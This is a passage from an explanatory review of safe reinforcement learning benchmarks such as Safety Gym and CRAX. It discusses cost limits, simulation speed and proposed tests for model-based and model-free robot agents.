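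The available evidence comes from SOOPER, which stayed within the limit after changes to the robot's motors and when Wendl and colleagues randomly disturbed each action by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. They conclude that this works as long as the starting policy is conservative enough, but that policy had to be prepared for the changes in advance.

### A limit of 25 allows routine violations

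The usual limit permits unsafe interactions on 2.5 per cent of steps. That might be acceptable for brushing against a curtain, but not for touching a person. Ray and colleagues leave the limit to the system's designer, and the right figure depends on what each unit of cost represents. In the SBSRL experiments, the real race car had a limit of 15, which allowed light contact with the tyres but not heavy collisions.

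There is some direct evidence that the usual limit on violations favours model-free methods. Tight limits sharply reduced the returns of PPO-Lagrangian, and Liu and colleagues found the same for CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. The planner SafeLOOP, however, kept a high return with a limit of 1, although it had easier observations. Tight limits may mainly hurt on-policy methods, because the off-policy method TD3 with PID control still did well with a limit of 5.

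### The case for simple tasks

A simple task makes it easier to find out why one method beats another. If two agents drive the same robot around the same kinds of hazards, a difference in their results can't come from better cameras or a more careful operator. Researchers can also repeat the test with 20 seeds and deliberately weakened versions of each method, which would be too expensive, and often unethical, if every violation damaged something. A method that can't steer a disc-shaped robot around painted circles is unlikely to be safe in a warehouse, although success on the benchmark proves little about warehouse safety.

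Many of the gaps come from default settings that researchers can change. Safety Gym lets users add robots, choose which objects carry a cost, redefine the cost function and control where objects appear. Ray and colleagues don't divide layouts into training and test sets, but their tool supports it. However, results from a customised task can't be compared directly with published ones. Running the standard task as well solves this but takes more computation.

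CRAX speeds up the extra computation that model-free methods need. Tomilin and colleagues measured peak simulation speeds 25 to 180 times those of Safety-Gymnasium. Their full evaluation took two weeks on one graphics processor, and they estimate that it would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium. They also tested transferring safe behaviour, which helped on some of the hardest tasks. However, they did not evaluate model-based methods, and they tested only constraints on expected cost.

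Simulation speed matters particularly when testing for rare accidents. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an accident happens less than once in 100,000 episodes, a tester needs about 300,000 accident-free episodes, or 300 million steps at 1,000 steps each. Simulating them would take five minutes at CRAX's peak speed of about a million steps per second on Point Goal, and between 4 and 28 hours at the 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second that Safety-Gymnasium reached. A planner that takes 0.4 seconds per step, as SafeLOOP did, would need almost four years on one machine, however fast the simulator.

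### Tests that could fill the gaps

Wang and colleagues propose checking a world model's predictions, the resulting plans, the robot's behaviour, and the system's operation after deployment. They recommend testing uncertainty estimates separately for different hazards, severity levels and time horizons, because a good average can hide overconfidence about rare dangers. They also suggest trying different actions from the same starting state to see whether the predicted future changes as it should.

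The most useful test for planners is to compare how they rank candidate plans with what those plans do. In Safety Gym, a researcher could save the simulator's state, run several of the planner's candidates from that point and record their true costs. A planner that predicts a cost of 0 for plan A and 1 for plan B will choose A, even when the true costs are 4 and 0. This can happen even if its predictions are accurate on average. Wang and colleagues add that testers should record how often the candidates include a known safe option, since perfect ranking can't help when every plan is dangerous. They found no established protocol for such comparisons.

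A model-free agent has no predicted plans to check, so comparisons between model-based and model-free agents have to rely on behaviour. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the severity of violations, the number of separate events, and their duration, which EMCC partly captures. They also want violations reported relative to exposure, such as distance travelled or hours of operation. Counting violations per metre would stop a robot from looking safe just because it stands still. Results on unfamiliar layouts, objects and dynamics should each appear separately from those on ordinary random layouts.

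Near misses can distinguish agents with the same cost. One robot might pass hazards at a distance of 0.01 units and another at 0.3, and both would have a cost of zero. A slight loss of grip could push the first into a hazard while leaving the second well clear.
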